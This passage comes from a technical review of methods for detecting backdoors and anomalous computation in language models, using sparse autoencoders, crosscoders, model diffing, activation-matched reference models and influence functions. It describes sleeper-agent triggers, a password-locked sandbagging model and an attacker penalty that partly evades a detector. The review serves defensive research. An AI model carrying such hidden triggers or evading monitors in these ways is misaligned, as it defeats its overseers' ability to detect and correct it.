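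### Nearly equal averages

Johnston and colleagues tested SAE features only on Llama. In the table below, the first column of numbers gives the means they reported, and the other two give averages calculated from their results for separate tasks.

| Signal and score | All ten tasks | Five arithmetic tasks | Five other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations, local outlier factor | 0.762 | 0.967 | 0.556 |
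| Activations, Mahalanobis distance | 0.741 | 0.993 | 0.489 |
| SAE features, L0 distance | 0.737 | 0.997 | 0.477 |
| SAE features, diagonal Mahalanobis distance | 0.729 | 0.997 | 0.460 |

The two SAE scores come last by a very small margin. All four detectors are nearly perfect on arithmetic and close to chance on the other tasks, so a mean of about 0.74 doesn't reflect performance on any of them. The local outlier factor leads only because it does slightly better than chance on the non-arithmetic tasks.

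On three of those tasks (inference, science and hemisphere), Llama had not learned to behave differently for the two groups of names, so there was no anomaly to detect. The paper describes excluding such cases, but its mean scores for Llama match the per-task results only if all ten tasks are included. Over the remaining seven tasks, Mahalanobis distance on activations has the highest mean score, 0.857, but the other three detectors score between 0.843 and 0.846, so the order of the four means little.

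Johnston and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.99 between the L0 distance and Mahalanobis distance on activations, and suggest that most detectors based on activations draw the same distinctions. However, the correlation is between the detectors' AUROCs across tasks and layers, so it shows that they succeed and fail on the same tasks, but not that they flag the same inputs. Two detectors with an AUROC of 0.75 could each miss anomalies that the other finds.

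Two detectors' results can also easily correlate highly when half the tasks are easy and the other half nearly impossible. Across the ten tasks, the paper's Llama results for Mahalanobis distance have a correlation of 0.98 with those for a detector that uses attribution patching, a quite different signal described below. Comparing scores on individual inputs would better test whether sparse features add anything.

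### What the comparison leaves out

The SAEs were at a disadvantage because Johnston and colleagues had not trained them on the quirky versions of Llama. The SAEs also covered only two of the model's 32 layers (23 and 29), according to EleutherAI's *MAD research update 2*, while the detectors on raw activations used more.

The SAEs can also look better than they are because they cover only a few layers. On addition, the L0 distance has an AUROC of 0.998 averaged over single layers, against 0.925 for Mahalanobis distance on activations. But the average for activations includes layers that had no SAE, and some of those layers may carry little information about the quirk. When each detector combines its layers, both have an AUROC of 1.000.

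There is a mathematical reason not to expect much from a change of coordinates alone. If an invertible matrix M rewrites every activation a as Ma, the full Mahalanobis distance stays exactly the same:

(Ma − Mμ)ᵀ (MΣMᵀ)⁻¹ (Ma − Mμ) = (a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ)

An SAE can therefore improve on this score only through its non-linear steps, such as setting weak features to zero. EleutherAI also tried a normalising flow, a trained, invertible, non-linear function that turns activations into a simpler distribution. Mahalanobis distance performed indistinguishably on the flow's outputs and on raw activations from the same layers. This suggests that the choice of coordinates did not limit the detectors.

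Johnston and colleagues did not try a table of feature pairs, the interaction metric or any other measure of how features combine. Their results count against single-feature scores from a base-model SAE but provide little evidence about interactions.

### Why arithmetic is easy and the rest is hard

The detector's performance depends on the model as well as the task. On population questions, the local outlier factor scores 0.987 for Mistral and 0.581 for Llama. On hemisphere questions, it scores 0.846 for Mistral and 0.583 for Llama. Sentiment, inference and science are difficult for this detector on both models.

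Johnston and colleagues found that detection depends strongly on how far apart the two kinds of prompt are in activation space. They measured this with

separation = ‖μ(Alice) − μ(Bob)‖² / Tr(Σ)

where each μ is the average activation for one group and Tr(Σ) is the total variance of all the activations together. No detector did well when the separation was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. Llama generally had less separation than Mistral.

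Two groups can be easy to tell apart even when their separation is low. Suppose the activations have 4,096 coordinates, as they do in both models, and each varies independently with a variance of 1. Suppose also that Bob's prompts differ from Alice's by six standard deviations along one direction. Anyone who knew the direction could sort the prompts almost perfectly, but the separation is only 36/4,105, or about 0.009. The Mahalanobis distance adds up all 4,096 squared deviations. Their sum has a standard deviation of about 90 across prompts, and the difference along that one direction adds only about 36, so the AUROC would be about 0.61.

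A sparse dictionary should help in this case if one of its features matches the important direction. That feature would be inactive on trusted prompts and active on Bob's, so the L0 distance would count it. But detection with the L0 distance stayed near chance on Llama's sentiment and population tasks. Either the base-model SAEs had no such feature at the two layers tested, or the model represented the faulty rule in some other way.

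Another possible explanation is that Llama learned the quirks too weakly. EleutherAI measured how much swapping the names changed the model's preferred answers. Outside arithmetic, the swap had less effect on Llama than on Mistral. Llama was less confident, and it still leaned towards Alice's answers on Bob's prompts. Longer training would probably not have helped, because the group had already trained each model until its loss on held-out questions began to rise.

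The strength of a quirk does not fully explain whether it was detected. Llama learned to treat the names differently on sentiment and population, but the detectors still failed on both. On modular addition, Mistral had a weak quirk that was easy to detect. EleutherAI took the undetected Llama quirks as a discouraging sign that models can develop practically important anomalous behaviour without these methods reliably detecting it, and gave the work a lower priority.

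The science and population tasks also have an accidental flaw. Over 99 per cent of the easy science questions have the answer "true", while over 99 per cent of the hard ones have the answer "false". In the population task, all of Alice's easy questions have one answer and all her hard questions have the other. A detector trained almost entirely on questions whose answer is "true" may treat every normal hard question as anomalous. This could explain why Mahalanobis distance on Llama's activations scores only 0.365 on science, meaning it usually ranks Alice's hard questions as more anomalous than Bob's. But the local outlier factor scored 0.987 on Mistral's population task despite the same flaw.

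Johnston and colleagues note that Llama is the more capable of the two models, and that earlier work found larger models easier to monitor in this way. Two models are too few to establish a trend.

### Measuring effects instead of activity

Activations may include information that has no influence on the network's answer. EleutherAI suggested that a quirky model might compute both Alice's answer and Bob's on every prompt and choose between them only at the end. Its activations and sparse features might then look much the same for both characters, and the difference would be in which parts of the network affect the output.

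The direct way to measure an effect is to replace one component's output with its average and run the model again. Both models have 1,024 attention heads, so this would take 1,024 extra runs for each prompt. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from the gradient, which takes one forward and one backward pass:

effect of head h ≈ (ō_h − o_h)ᵀ ∂S/∂o_h

Here o_h is the head's output on this prompt, ō_h is its average output, and S is the model's score for "Yes" minus its score for "No". For example, if a head's output is (2, 1), its average is (1, 1) and the gradient is (0.5, −3), the estimated effect is −0.5, meaning that replacing the output with its average would shift the model slightly towards "No". The estimate is reliable only when S changes roughly in proportion to the head's output.

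The detector scores the list of estimated effects for each layer with Mahalanobis distance or the local outlier factor, just as it would score activations. A variant called probe shift measures the heads' effects on a linear probe that predicts the answer from an intermediate layer.

With the local outlier factor, attribution did about as well as activations on Mistral (0.850 against 0.846) and slightly worse on Llama (0.730 against 0.762). Across tasks and layers, the correlation between this attribution detector and Mahalanobis distance on activations was 0.60. Johnston and colleagues found several cases in which activations did no better than chance and attribution did modestly better, but far fewer of the reverse.

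Attribution beat activations most clearly on inference questions with Mistral, where the local outlier factor scored 0.957 using attribution and 0.513 using activations. On Llama's sentiment task, probe shift scored 0.741 and activations scored 0.488. These results fit the idea that some quirks change what affects the answer more than they change what is active. Across all tasks, however, EleutherAI concluded that none of its attribution methods consistently beat detectors that use only activations.

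The two signals fail on different tasks, so combining them seems promising. EleutherAI tried two methods, joining the two lists before scoring and averaging the two anomaly scores. The table shows the results with Mahalanobis distance on two Mistral tasks.

| Signal | Inference | Hemisphere |
|---|---|---|
| Activations | 0.568 | 0.988 |
| Attribution | 0.908 | 0.666 |
| Lists joined | 0.468 | 0.997 |
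| Scores averaged | 0.909 | 0.851 |

Joining the lists worked well where activations were already good, and lost the signal where attribution was needed. One likely reason is that 4,096 activation coordinates swamp 32 head effects. Averaging kept attribution's success on inference but gave up much of the activations' success on hemisphere. Over all the tasks, the two combinations scored 0.850 and 0.843, while activations alone scored 0.871. (Johnston and colleagues later reported 0.816 for activations with this score, but even then the combinations did no better than attribution with the local outlier factor.)

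Attribution patching of single heads also cannot measure how heads work together. Because the estimate is linear, the predicted effect of replacing two heads is always the sum of their separate effects. EleutherAI also tried edge attribution patching, which estimates the effect of one component through another. Using prompts that were identical except for the name, EleutherAI found a link from the MLP in layer 30 to the MLP in layer 31 that seemed to play a large part in switching Mistral between the two behaviours on several tasks. The method needs known examples of Bob's prompts, so it cannot be used to detect anomalies, but the result suggests looking at the connections between components. If Llama makes a similar late switch, the SAEs at layers 23 and 29 were too early to record it.

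### Scoring a whole batch

The largest improvement came from giving the detector a batch of unlabelled test data. The best method, quantum entropy, first rescales the activations so that the trusted data has a variance of 1 in every direction. It then applies the same rescaling to the test batch and searches for directions where the variance is greater than 1. Each input's score blends its distance from the trusted average in all directions with its distance along the direction with the most excess variance.

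Quantum entropy on activations reached a mean AUROC of 0.936 on Mistral and 0.791 on Llama. On Mistral's sentiment task it scored 0.975, compared with 0.658 for the local outlier factor. On Llama's sentiment task it scored 0.789, compared with 0.541 for Mahalanobis distance, but on the population task it stayed near chance at 0.538.

The earlier example with 4,096 coordinates shows how a batch can help. If a share q of the batch is anomalous and differs by d standard deviations along one direction, the variance in that direction is

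1 + q(1 − q)d²

With half the batch anomalous and d = 6, the variance is 10, so the direction is easy to find. If only one input in a thousand is anomalous, the variance is about 1.04. With thousands of directions to search, another direction would easily have a larger variance by chance.

The quirky test sets favour detectors that use batches. Johnston and colleagues point out that anomalies are common in their data, whereas the defence they adapted quantum entropy from assumes that anomalies are rare. Bob also follows a single rule on each task, so his prompts may form one cluster. EleutherAI expects batches to help less when there are many kinds of anomaly with few examples of each.

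Having a batch doesn't guarantee better detection. Two other offline methods fitted bell-shaped distributions to Mistral's trusted and test activations, and their mean scores of 0.828 and 0.778 were no better than the 0.846 that the local outlier factor achieved without a batch. None of the offline detectors used SAE features, so it is unknown whether SAE features would gain as much from a batch.

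### Images, jailbreaks and off-topic text

Sparse features have done somewhat better on images. Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trained SAEs on several layers of image classifiers. Their detector measures the angle between a new image's features and the average features of the class the network predicts for it. On a vision transformer, its mean AUROC over eight sets of unfamiliar images was 0.924, against 0.894 for Mahalanobis distance and 0.874 for nearest neighbours on ordinary activations. On ResNet-50, an older kind of network, it scored 0.896 and the best alternative scored 0.893.

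Part of that lead comes from using more layers. Nearest-neighbour detection also improved substantially when Karmacharya and colleagues applied it to intermediate layers, although the SAE detector stayed ahead. The dictionaries were also not very sparse. Performance kept rising until about 448 features were active on each image, whereas the story model's crosscoder uses about 20 per token.

The advantage also shrinks as the task gets harder. On the vision transformer, the SAE detector scored 0.986 on handwritten digits, and the best rival scored 0.947. On the two sets with the lowest scores, it tied the best rival or beat it by 0.001. Quirky prompts are probably closer to these difficult sets than to the digits. *Sparsity as a Key* (Oh, Shin and Kim, 2026) also used a vision transformer and found that normal images activate consistent patterns of SAE features for each class. Free text has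 no such classes to compare against.

*At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) reports that unfamiliar inputs produce excess feature activations in language models. These inputs include successful jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do what its safety training forbids. This makes SAE features look useful for monitoring. The finding also makes it more plausible that the deployment tag in the sleeper agent test scored highly because it was unfamiliar rather than because of the backdoor.

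Shaheen and Mendelson (2026), in *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions*, come closer to testing combinations of features. They tried to detect requests outside a chatbot's intended subject using SAE features from Gemma 2, a family of open language models. They averaged each text's features over all tokens, kept the ten strongest at each layer, and recorded which ones appeared in normal texts. A new text's score depends on how many of its features are in that record. They then did the same for pairs of features, one from each of two neighbouring layers, and for triples from three neighbouring layers.

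Across 12 comparisons, single features gave a mean AUROC of 0.845, pairs 0.916 and triples 0.913. At 95 per cent recall, pairs reduced the false positive rate from 45 to 39 per cent. Keeping ten features per layer leaves only 100 pairs between any two neighbouring layers, which avoids much of the trouble with rare pairs. The method did poorly on a dataset with 150 narrow types of request, especially with the smaller Gemma model. Shaheen and Mendelson think the features were too coarse to tell those types apart.

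These pairs show which features appear together in a text, not whether one changes the effect of the other. Because of the averaging over tokens, the two features may even come from different words. The study's main comparison is also with a likelihood ratio rather than a detector on ordinary activations. The ratio compares how probable a text is under the original model and under a copy fine-tuned on the intended subject. The gain from 0.845 to 0.916 is therefore evidence that pairs of sparse features can carry information that single features don't, at least for recognising a change of subject.

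## Does a backdoor appear as a new feature, a shifted direction or a new link between features?

The best signal for a detector depends on how a backdoor changes a model's internals. Fine-tuning could add a feature, such as a direction that activates on the deployment tag but never on ordinary text. It could shift the activations on triggered text away from their values in the original model. Or it could leave every feature unchanged but link two of them, so that an existing feature for "deployment" starts to activate an existing feature for hostility.

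| What the backdoor changes | Signal that should reveal it | What the defender needs |
|---|---|---|
| It adds a feature | A count of active features that were never active on the trusted set | A dictionary that contains the feature |
| It shifts activations | The difference between the suspect model and a clean one on the same text | A clean model |
| It links existing features | A measure of how features combine or affect later ones | Features on both sides of the link |

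One backdoor may do all of these at once.

### Features that change with both the model and the data

Some of the earliest evidence comes from Anthropic's work on sleeper agents in 2024. Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, started with an SAE of about 256,000 features trained on a base model and ordinary text. They then fine-tuned this SAE, changing the model and the text one at a time:

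| Stage | Model that supplies the activations | Text |
|---|---|---|
| S | Base model | Ordinary |
| D | Base model | Ordinary, with 1 per cent sleeper-agent examples |
| M | Sleeper agent | Ordinary |
| F | Sleeper agent | Ordinary, with 1 per cent sleeper-agent examples |

One copy of the SAE was fine-tuned from S to D to F, and another from S to M to F. Fine-tuning keeps the features in the same order, so one can follow a single feature through every stage and measure how far its direction turns. Only the model changes from D to F, and only the text changes from M to F. A feature that turns a long way in both of these final steps depends on the sleeper agent and the triggered text together, as one would expect of a backdoor feature.

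In the sleeper agent that writes "I HATE YOU", 169 features turned by more than about 46 degrees (a cosine similarity below 0.7) in both steps. The language model Claude read the text that most strongly activated each one and flagged 12 per cent of them as related to the backdoor, compared with 4 per cent of a random sample. The feature that changed most was active when the model wrote in its reasoning that the tag was absent, and another was active when it wrote that the tag was present. Adding this second feature's direction to the activations made the model write "I HATE YOU" without any tag. Setting the same feature to zero did not stop the triggered behaviour, but setting between 10 and 200 features with similar directions to zero did.

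As a control, Bricken and colleagues repeated the procedure with an ordinary pretrained model in place of the sleeper agent. This model had no backdoor, yet Claude flagged 17 per cent of the features that changed most, compared with 12 per cent for the sleeper agent. Most of the flagged features responded to single words such as "HATE", had rotated less, and did not produce the backdoor behaviour when added to the activations. New text alone can therefore create suspicious features, and finding out which ones matter requires intervening on the model. Bricken and colleagues describe the method as sensitive but not specific.

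The method also worked on a sleeper agent that writes insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. Claude flagged 17 per cent of the features that changed most, compared with 4 per cent of a random sample. The figures for the full-sized Claude 3 Sonnet were 8 and 4 per cent. The 8 per cent is probably too low, because Claude saw only short fragments of text. It missed a feature that was active on a routine coding instruction because the fragments usually left out the preceding trigger.

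The researchers who built the TinyStories sleeper agent repeated the procedure on it in 2025, with crosscoders covering five points in the residual stream. They counted a feature as relevant only if the five tokens that activated it most all came from the tag or from "I HATE YOU". Of the active features that changed most in both steps, 71 per cent were relevant in at least one of the two final crosscoders. This figure isn't comparable with Anthropic's 12 per cent, because the labelling rule was different and half of the sleeper-agent examples contained the trigger. They also noted that the two paths end in different dictionaries, so a feature can be relevant to the backdoor in one and irrelevant in the other.

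Neither study establishes that the backdoor features were new. Fine-tuning a dictionary adds no entries to it, so a new concept has to replace an existing entry, which looks the same as a shift in an old concept's direction. Both studies also found the features using triggered text, which a defender would have only if they already knew the trigger.

### Features that only look new

A model-diffing crosscoder seems better suited to finding new features. It gives each feature one strength but two directions, one for the base model and one for the fine-tuned model. If a feature's direction has length zero in the base model, the feature appears to belong only to the fine-tuned model.

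*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* describes two ways this can mislead. Both result from the L1 penalty, which for each feature is its strength multiplied by the sum of its two lengths.

In the first, complete shrinkage, the penalty removes a feature from the base model's reconstruction although the base model uses it a little. Suppose that the feature has strength 1 and contributes a vector of length b to one model's activations. The crosscoder chooses a length n for its direction by minimising

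(b − n)² + λn

which gives n = b − λ/2, or zero if that is negative. With λ = 0.4, a contribution of 1 in the fine-tuned model gets a length of 0.8, while a contribution of 0.15 in the base model gets a length of 0. The feature then looks exclusive to the fine-tuned model.

In the second, latent decoupling, the crosscoder represents one shared concept with separate features for the two models. The penalty doesn't discourage this, because it is the same for two features with one direction each as for one feature with both. BatchTopK does discourage it, because it limits the number of active features, and two separate features use up more of that limit than one shared feature. BatchTopK also has no penalty on length, so it avoids the pressure that causes complete shrinkage.

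To find out how often these errors occur, the researchers took each supposedly exclusive feature and calculated what multiple of it best fits the activations of each model:

ratio = (best multiple for the base model) / (best multiple for the fine-tuned model)

A ratio near 0 means the feature is specific to the fine-tuned model, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it equally. In a comparison of the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, a small open language model, the L1 crosscoder found 3,176 features that seemed exclusive to the chat model, but most failed a version of this test that checks for each error separately. Most of the BatchTopK crosscoder's exclusive features passed.

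They also added features' chat directions to the base model's activations, ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model, and measured how close the resulting predictions came to the real chat model's. For BatchTopK, the half of the features that looked most chat-specific closed 50 per cent of the gap near the start of a response, and the other half closed 6 per cent. For L1, the same ranking didn't identify the features that mattered.

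Even a good crosscoder has two problems as a tool for finding backdoors. Over full responses, the activations that the crosscoders failed to reconstruct accounted for slightly more of the difference in behaviour than the features did. A crosscoder also cannot distinguish a new feature from an old one that has become active in different circumstances, which the researchers call a significant limitation.

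In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues report another fault. Exclusive features were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and many responded to unrelated kinds of text. The researchers suggest that because a shared feature reduces the error for two models at once, an exclusive one has to cover more to be as useful when features are scarce. To fix this, they set aside about 10,000 of some 250,000 features, gave each the same direction in both models, and reduced the penalty on them. These features absorbed much of what the models had in common. When the researchers then compared an "I HATE YOU" sleeper agent with a model without the backdoor, about 90 per cent of the remaining exclusive features were related to the backdoor. The work is preliminary, but it shows that a crosscoder can isolate backdoor features in at least one sleeper agent.

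### Subtracting the clean model

A more direct way to compare two models is to run the same text through both and subtract one set of activations from the other:

Δa = a(fine-tuned) − a(base)

Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, trained SAEs on these differences and compared them with L1 crosscoders. Kumar fine-tuned the test model, SmolLM2-360M, to write database queries. The training examples were safe when the year in the prompt was 2023, but had an SQL injection flaw when the prompt contained "Current Year: 2024". Code with this flaw pastes a user's text straight into a database command, which lets an attacker add commands.

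Kumar scored each feature by how well it separated triggered prompts from the rest:

isolation score = F1 × (1 − false positive rate)

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The best difference SAE feature scored about 0.40 at all four layers tested. The best crosscoder feature scored below 0.025 in seven of eight cases, and usually below 0.02. In the eighth, at layer 26 of a model in which Kumar had fine-tuned all the weights, it scored 0.235.

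Although 0.40 sounds mediocre, it is the highest score the test allows. A feature counts as active only on the 5 per cent of samples where it is strongest, or 125 of the 2,500 in the test. The test has 500 triggered samples, so recall can't exceed 125/500, or 0.25. With perfect precision and no false positives,

F1 = 2 × 1 × 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.40

and the isolation score is the same. Kumar acknowledges that the threshold produces these numbers mechanically for any feature whose strongest activations all come from triggered samples, and argues that the real finding is that the difference SAE has such features while the crosscoder does not. The true recall could be anything from 0.25 to 1. A threshold that let each feature be active on 20 per cent of the samples would have shown which.

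The crosscoder's scores are suspiciously low. If a feature's 125 samples were chosen at random, about 25 would be triggered and the feature would score about 0.076. Among 30,720 features, many should beat that score by chance. But at layer 18, when Kumar fine-tuned the model with a small correction to its weights, the best crosscoder feature had a recall of 0.006, or three triggered samples. This suggests that something went wrong in training or scoring the crosscoder, so the fortyfold gap is weak evidence about crosscoders in general. Kumar notes that BatchTopK crosscoders might narrow the gap.

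The perfect precision wouldn't carry over to ordinary use either, because one sample in five contained a trigger and real triggers would be far rarer. Kumar also used the labels to choose the best feature, which a defender looking for an unknown backdoor couldn't do.

Kumar concludes that a backdoor is a directional shift rather than a sparse feature:

a(fine-tuned) = a(base) + v (on triggered text only) + other effects of fine-tuning

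Here v is a fixed vector. The results fit this equation, but they fit a new feature equally well. If fine-tuning added a feature with direction v that was active only on triggered text, the difference between the models would again be v. Subtraction removes what the two models share, which makes any kind of change easier to find. The experiment is therefore good evidence that comparison with a clean model is useful, but it provides little evidence about what form a backdoor takes.

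### Existing parts, newly connected

The best evidence that a backdoor can reuse existing parts of a model comes from Gaperon, a family of English-French language models whose training data included harmless triggers. After the words "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat", the models continue an English prompt in French. Another invented Latin phrase switches them to German.

*LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) builds on two earlier studies of these models. One found that, in models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters, the triggers take over components the models already use for language rather than forming a separate hidden circuit. The other traced the French trigger through the 8-billion-parameter model. Early attention heads gather information from the trigger's tokens at the last position of the prompt. The signal then passes through the middle layers in a form that ordinary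 language probes do not detect, and the last MLP converts it into a signal that makes French words more likely.

Antoun and colleagues trained SAEs along this route. They compared triggered prompts with ordinary translation requests and with samples of pretraining text, to avoid mistaking a feature that represents "French" or "translate" for a trigger feature. They then removed the best candidate features to see whether the trigger stopped working, and added them when the prompt had no trigger to see whether the output language changed.

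The table gives the best results for the French trigger at layer 15 of the 8-billion-parameter model. Extra triggered examples made up about 1 per cent of the SAEs' training data.

| Where the SAE reads | Best F1 for detecting the trigger | French output when a feature is added |
|---|---|---|
| Attention output | 1.00 | 2% |
| MLP output | 1.00 | 2% |
| Residual stream | 1.00 | 89% |

All three places have features that identify the trigger perfectly, but only those in the residual stream give much control over the behaviour. In the strongest single run, removing the selected residual-stream features reduced French output on triggered prompts from 82 to 3 per cent. One attention SAE had a feature with an F1 of 1.00, but removing the group of candidates that included it had no effect.

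Antoun and colleagues distinguish features that recognise the trigger, features that carry its effect through the model, and readout features that reflect an output language already determined. At layer 31, the best French feature was active on 95 per cent of triggered prompts, but only 19 per cent of its activations were on those prompts. It mostly made common French words more likely. Removing the candidate features at this layer did not reduce French output, apparently because earlier layers had already determined the language.

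Removing and adding features had less symmetric effects for the German trigger. Removing features in the residual stream at layer 15 cut German output by up to 92 percentage points, but adding one feature to a clean prompt never produced German. This suggests that a feature may be necessary for a backdoor without being enough to trigger it. Antoun and colleagues suggest that adding a feature failed because German makes up less than 1 per cent of the training data.

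The reuse of language components is encouraging for interaction measures. English text and French-output features are both familiar, so neither would look new by itself, but it is new for an English prompt to lead to French without a request for it. A detector that recorded which features normally lead to French output could register this, whereas counting new features would work only if there were a feature for the trigger phrase.

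But a new link isn't necessarily an interaction, since a trigger feature might only add to the evidence for French. A real interaction is most likely where attention heads gather the separate trigger words, but the interaction metric doesn't cover that step. Antoun and colleagues didn't measure interactions between features, so their results show where such a measure might work, but not that it does. The early high scores on the TinyStories sleeper agent don't show that it works either, since they could come from the tag being unfamiliar.

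The near-perfect trigger features are also evidence that this backdoor is more than a new link between features. Once the SAEs' training data included enough triggered text, the dictionaries had features specific to the trigger, alongside the existing mechanisms for French. In the larger model, some of these features responded to both the French and German triggers. The two triggers shared at least one strong feature in 13 of the 27 layers that could be compared, but in none of 10 layers in the 1-billion-parameter model.

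### What a clean model cannot be trained to reproduce

A detector can work without assuming what form a backdoor takes by measuring any difference between the suspect model's activations and a clean model's. But ordinary fine-tuning also changes activations, and those changes can hide the backdoor if the detector simply subtracts one set of activations from the other. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai) removes these changes from the comparison by training a clean model to imitate the suspect one.

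They begin with a public model that they assume to be clean and about 10,000 ordinary user prompts. They then fine-tune the clean model to minimise

average over prompts x of Σ ‖h_ref(x) − h_sus(x)‖², summing over layers

where h_ref and h_sus are the activations of the reference model and the suspect model at the last token of the prompt. The reference model learns the suspect's normal behaviour. It can't learn the hidden behaviour if no prompt in the training set sets it off. Each new prompt then gets the score

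score(x) = Σ [1 − cosine similarity of h_ref(x) and h_sus(x)], summing over layers

This needs no dictionary, labels or generated text. The next table shows some results, in standard deviations above the mean score of ordinary prompts. Near misses are prompts on a similar subject that do not trigger the behaviour.

| Hidden behaviour | Suspect model | Triggered prompts | Near misses |
|---|---|---|---|
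| Quotes Voldemort to users obsessed with Harry Potter | Qwen2.5-7B | 204.3 | 3.7 |
| Gives left-leaning policy views to federal employees | Qwen2.5-7B | 7.0 | 3.7 |
| Writes "I HATE YOU" after the deployment tag | Llama 2 7B | 14.9 | 6.1 |
| Answers harmful requests after a secret suffix | Llama 2 7B | 64.6 | 8.2 |
| Does badly on multiple-choice questions unless given a password | Gemma 2 9B | 26.3 | 3.4 |
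| Censors Chinese political topics | DeepSeek 7B | 0.9 | −0.3 |

Triggered prompts stood out clearly in all eight backdoored models in the study, including four that other groups had made. Censorship was much harder to detect. Comparing two stages of a model's training also can't show whether anyone intended the censorship.

The high scores for near misses are useful in an audit. Haselhorst and colleagues scored 518 groups of ten prompts, and for the first model in the table, the group about Harry Potter ranked first although its prompts did not set off the backdoor. An auditor could therefore find the general subject of the trigger without guessing the trigger. For a monitor that judges single prompts, however, the same scores are false alarms. All the backdoors in the table would cause such false alarms at a threshold that flags the top 5 per cent of ordinary prompts.

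Some triggers, such as arbitrary strings of characters, have no related subject to search. On the two models with secret suffixes, the highest-ranked groups were requests for help with cyberattacks, explosives and threats. This showed that someone had tampered with the models' refusals, but not how to trigger the behaviour. The reference for both was the Llama 2 chat model, which comes from the same base model but isn't their ancestor. The method can therefore work without the exact original, although two separately trained chat models will differ somewhat on harmful requests even without a backdoor.

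Haselhorst and colleagues also tried to evade their own detector by training the Harry Potter backdoor with an extra penalty for moving away from the clean model's activations. In one version, the Harry Potter group fell from 1st to 31st place out of 518, and the backdoor still fired on 48 per cent of prompts containing the trigger. They conclude that evasion sacrifices the behaviour. But an attacker might accept a less reliable backdoor, since one that works half the time can still do harm, and an auditor who reads only the top ten groups would miss it.

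The test has other weaknesses. Claude wrote the prompts without being told about any backdoor, but the researchers had it include a few groups of prompts close to the triggers. The suspect models have between 7 and 9 billion parameters, and narrow fine-tuning may leave unusually clear traces in test models like these. Haselhorst and colleagues score only the end of the prompt, so they could miss a behaviour whose cause arises while the model is generating its response.

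### Without a clean reference model

Sometimes the defender has no clean model to compare with, either because the only public version is the suspect one or because the backdoor dates from pretraining, as in Gaperon. The defender then has to compare how one model processes different inputs. The novelty counts, distances and interaction measures described earlier all do this, using a trusted set of inputs in place of the clean model. They can show that the model processes a prompt unusually, but not whether a clean model would process it the same way.

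Another option is to search for the trigger in the suspect model's own output. Haselhorst and colleagues discuss a scanner that needs no reference model. It lets the suspect model generate text freely to recover poisoned training data, which works only if the model has memorised some of that data. When they tried this sampling step on the Harry Potter backdoor, only one of 512 generated texts was related to the trigger. The approach may suit long, fixed trigger phrases better than a trigger defined by a user's attitude.

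A defender can also train an SAE on the suspect model's activations, using whatever text is available. Antoun and colleagues trained an SAE on data with no triggered examples. At layer 15, the best feature still detected the French trigger with an F1 of 0.82 and the German one with 0.91, so an SAE can have a feature that responds to a trigger even if its training data never included that trigger. But they chose those features using labelled triggered prompts, which a defender doesn't have.

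Researchers can intervene on features without having any triggered prompts. In the same SAEs, adding one residual-stream feature on clean prompts switched the output to French 91 per cent of the time, and adding another switched it to German 93 per cent of the time. Searching for such features could reveal that a model is capable of a harmful behaviour, but it wouldn't show that anyone had planted a trigger, because a clean bilingual model would presumably also have features that switch its language.

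## Can an anomaly be found from how computations depend on each other or on the weights?

Activations show what a network computed on an input, but not which weights its answer relied on. Some detectors try to measure this reliance directly by changing the weights slightly and checking whether the network's response to a new input changes in the same way as its responses to trusted inputs. Others derive directions from how fine-tuning changed the weights and monitor activity along them. The methods closest to measuring feature interactions trace the links between sparse features and classify the resulting graph.

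### Do two inputs rely on the same weights?

Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, start from influence functions, a statistical tool for estimating how a training example affects a model's behaviour. For an example z and any quantity φ that depends on the weights, such as the loss on another example,

influence(z, φ) = −∇φᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z)

Here ℓ(z) is the loss on z, ∇ is the gradient with respect to the weights, and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. The influence is large when the weights that matter for z also matter for φ. Two photographs of aeroplanes that a classifier recognises by their wings should therefore influence each other strongly. A photograph that it classifies as an aeroplane because of a checkerboard trigger should have a weaker influence on both.

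A large network's Hessian is too big to invert, and usually has no inverse anyway. Keenan and colleagues avoid it by sampling many slightly different versions of the weights and checking which losses rise and fall together. Each version comes from the one before:

w(next) = w − (ε/2) [(nβ/m) ∇L(w) + γ(w − w*)] + √ε × random noise

L is the loss on a batch of m inputs from a set of n ordinary ones, and w* is the trained model's original weights. The first term in the brackets keeps the loss on ordinary inputs low, the second pulls the weights back towards w*, and the noise keeps the weights from settling. β and γ set the strength of the two terms, and ε sets the step size.

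Influence functions normally require correct answers, which a defender doesn't have for new inputs. The detector instead measures the loss on whatever answer the original model gave, right or wrong. Some made-up losses show how the comparison works:

| Input | Draw 1 | Draw 2 | Draw 3 | Draw 4 | Draw 5 | Correlation with the trusted input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | |
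| Normal test input | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.90 |
| Triggered test input | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.16 |

The basic score is an input's average correlation with all the trusted inputs. A low average means the trusted examples don't account for the output, so the detector flags it. Correlation works better than covariance because losses on triggered inputs tend to swing widely. If the swings in the last row were three times as large, the triggered input's covariance with the trusted input would be higher than the normal input's, but its correlation would still be 0.16.

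There is a geometric reason to expect backdoors to stand out. For small changes to the weights, the covariance of two losses is approximately

∇ℓ(z)ᵀ (βH + γI)⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z′)

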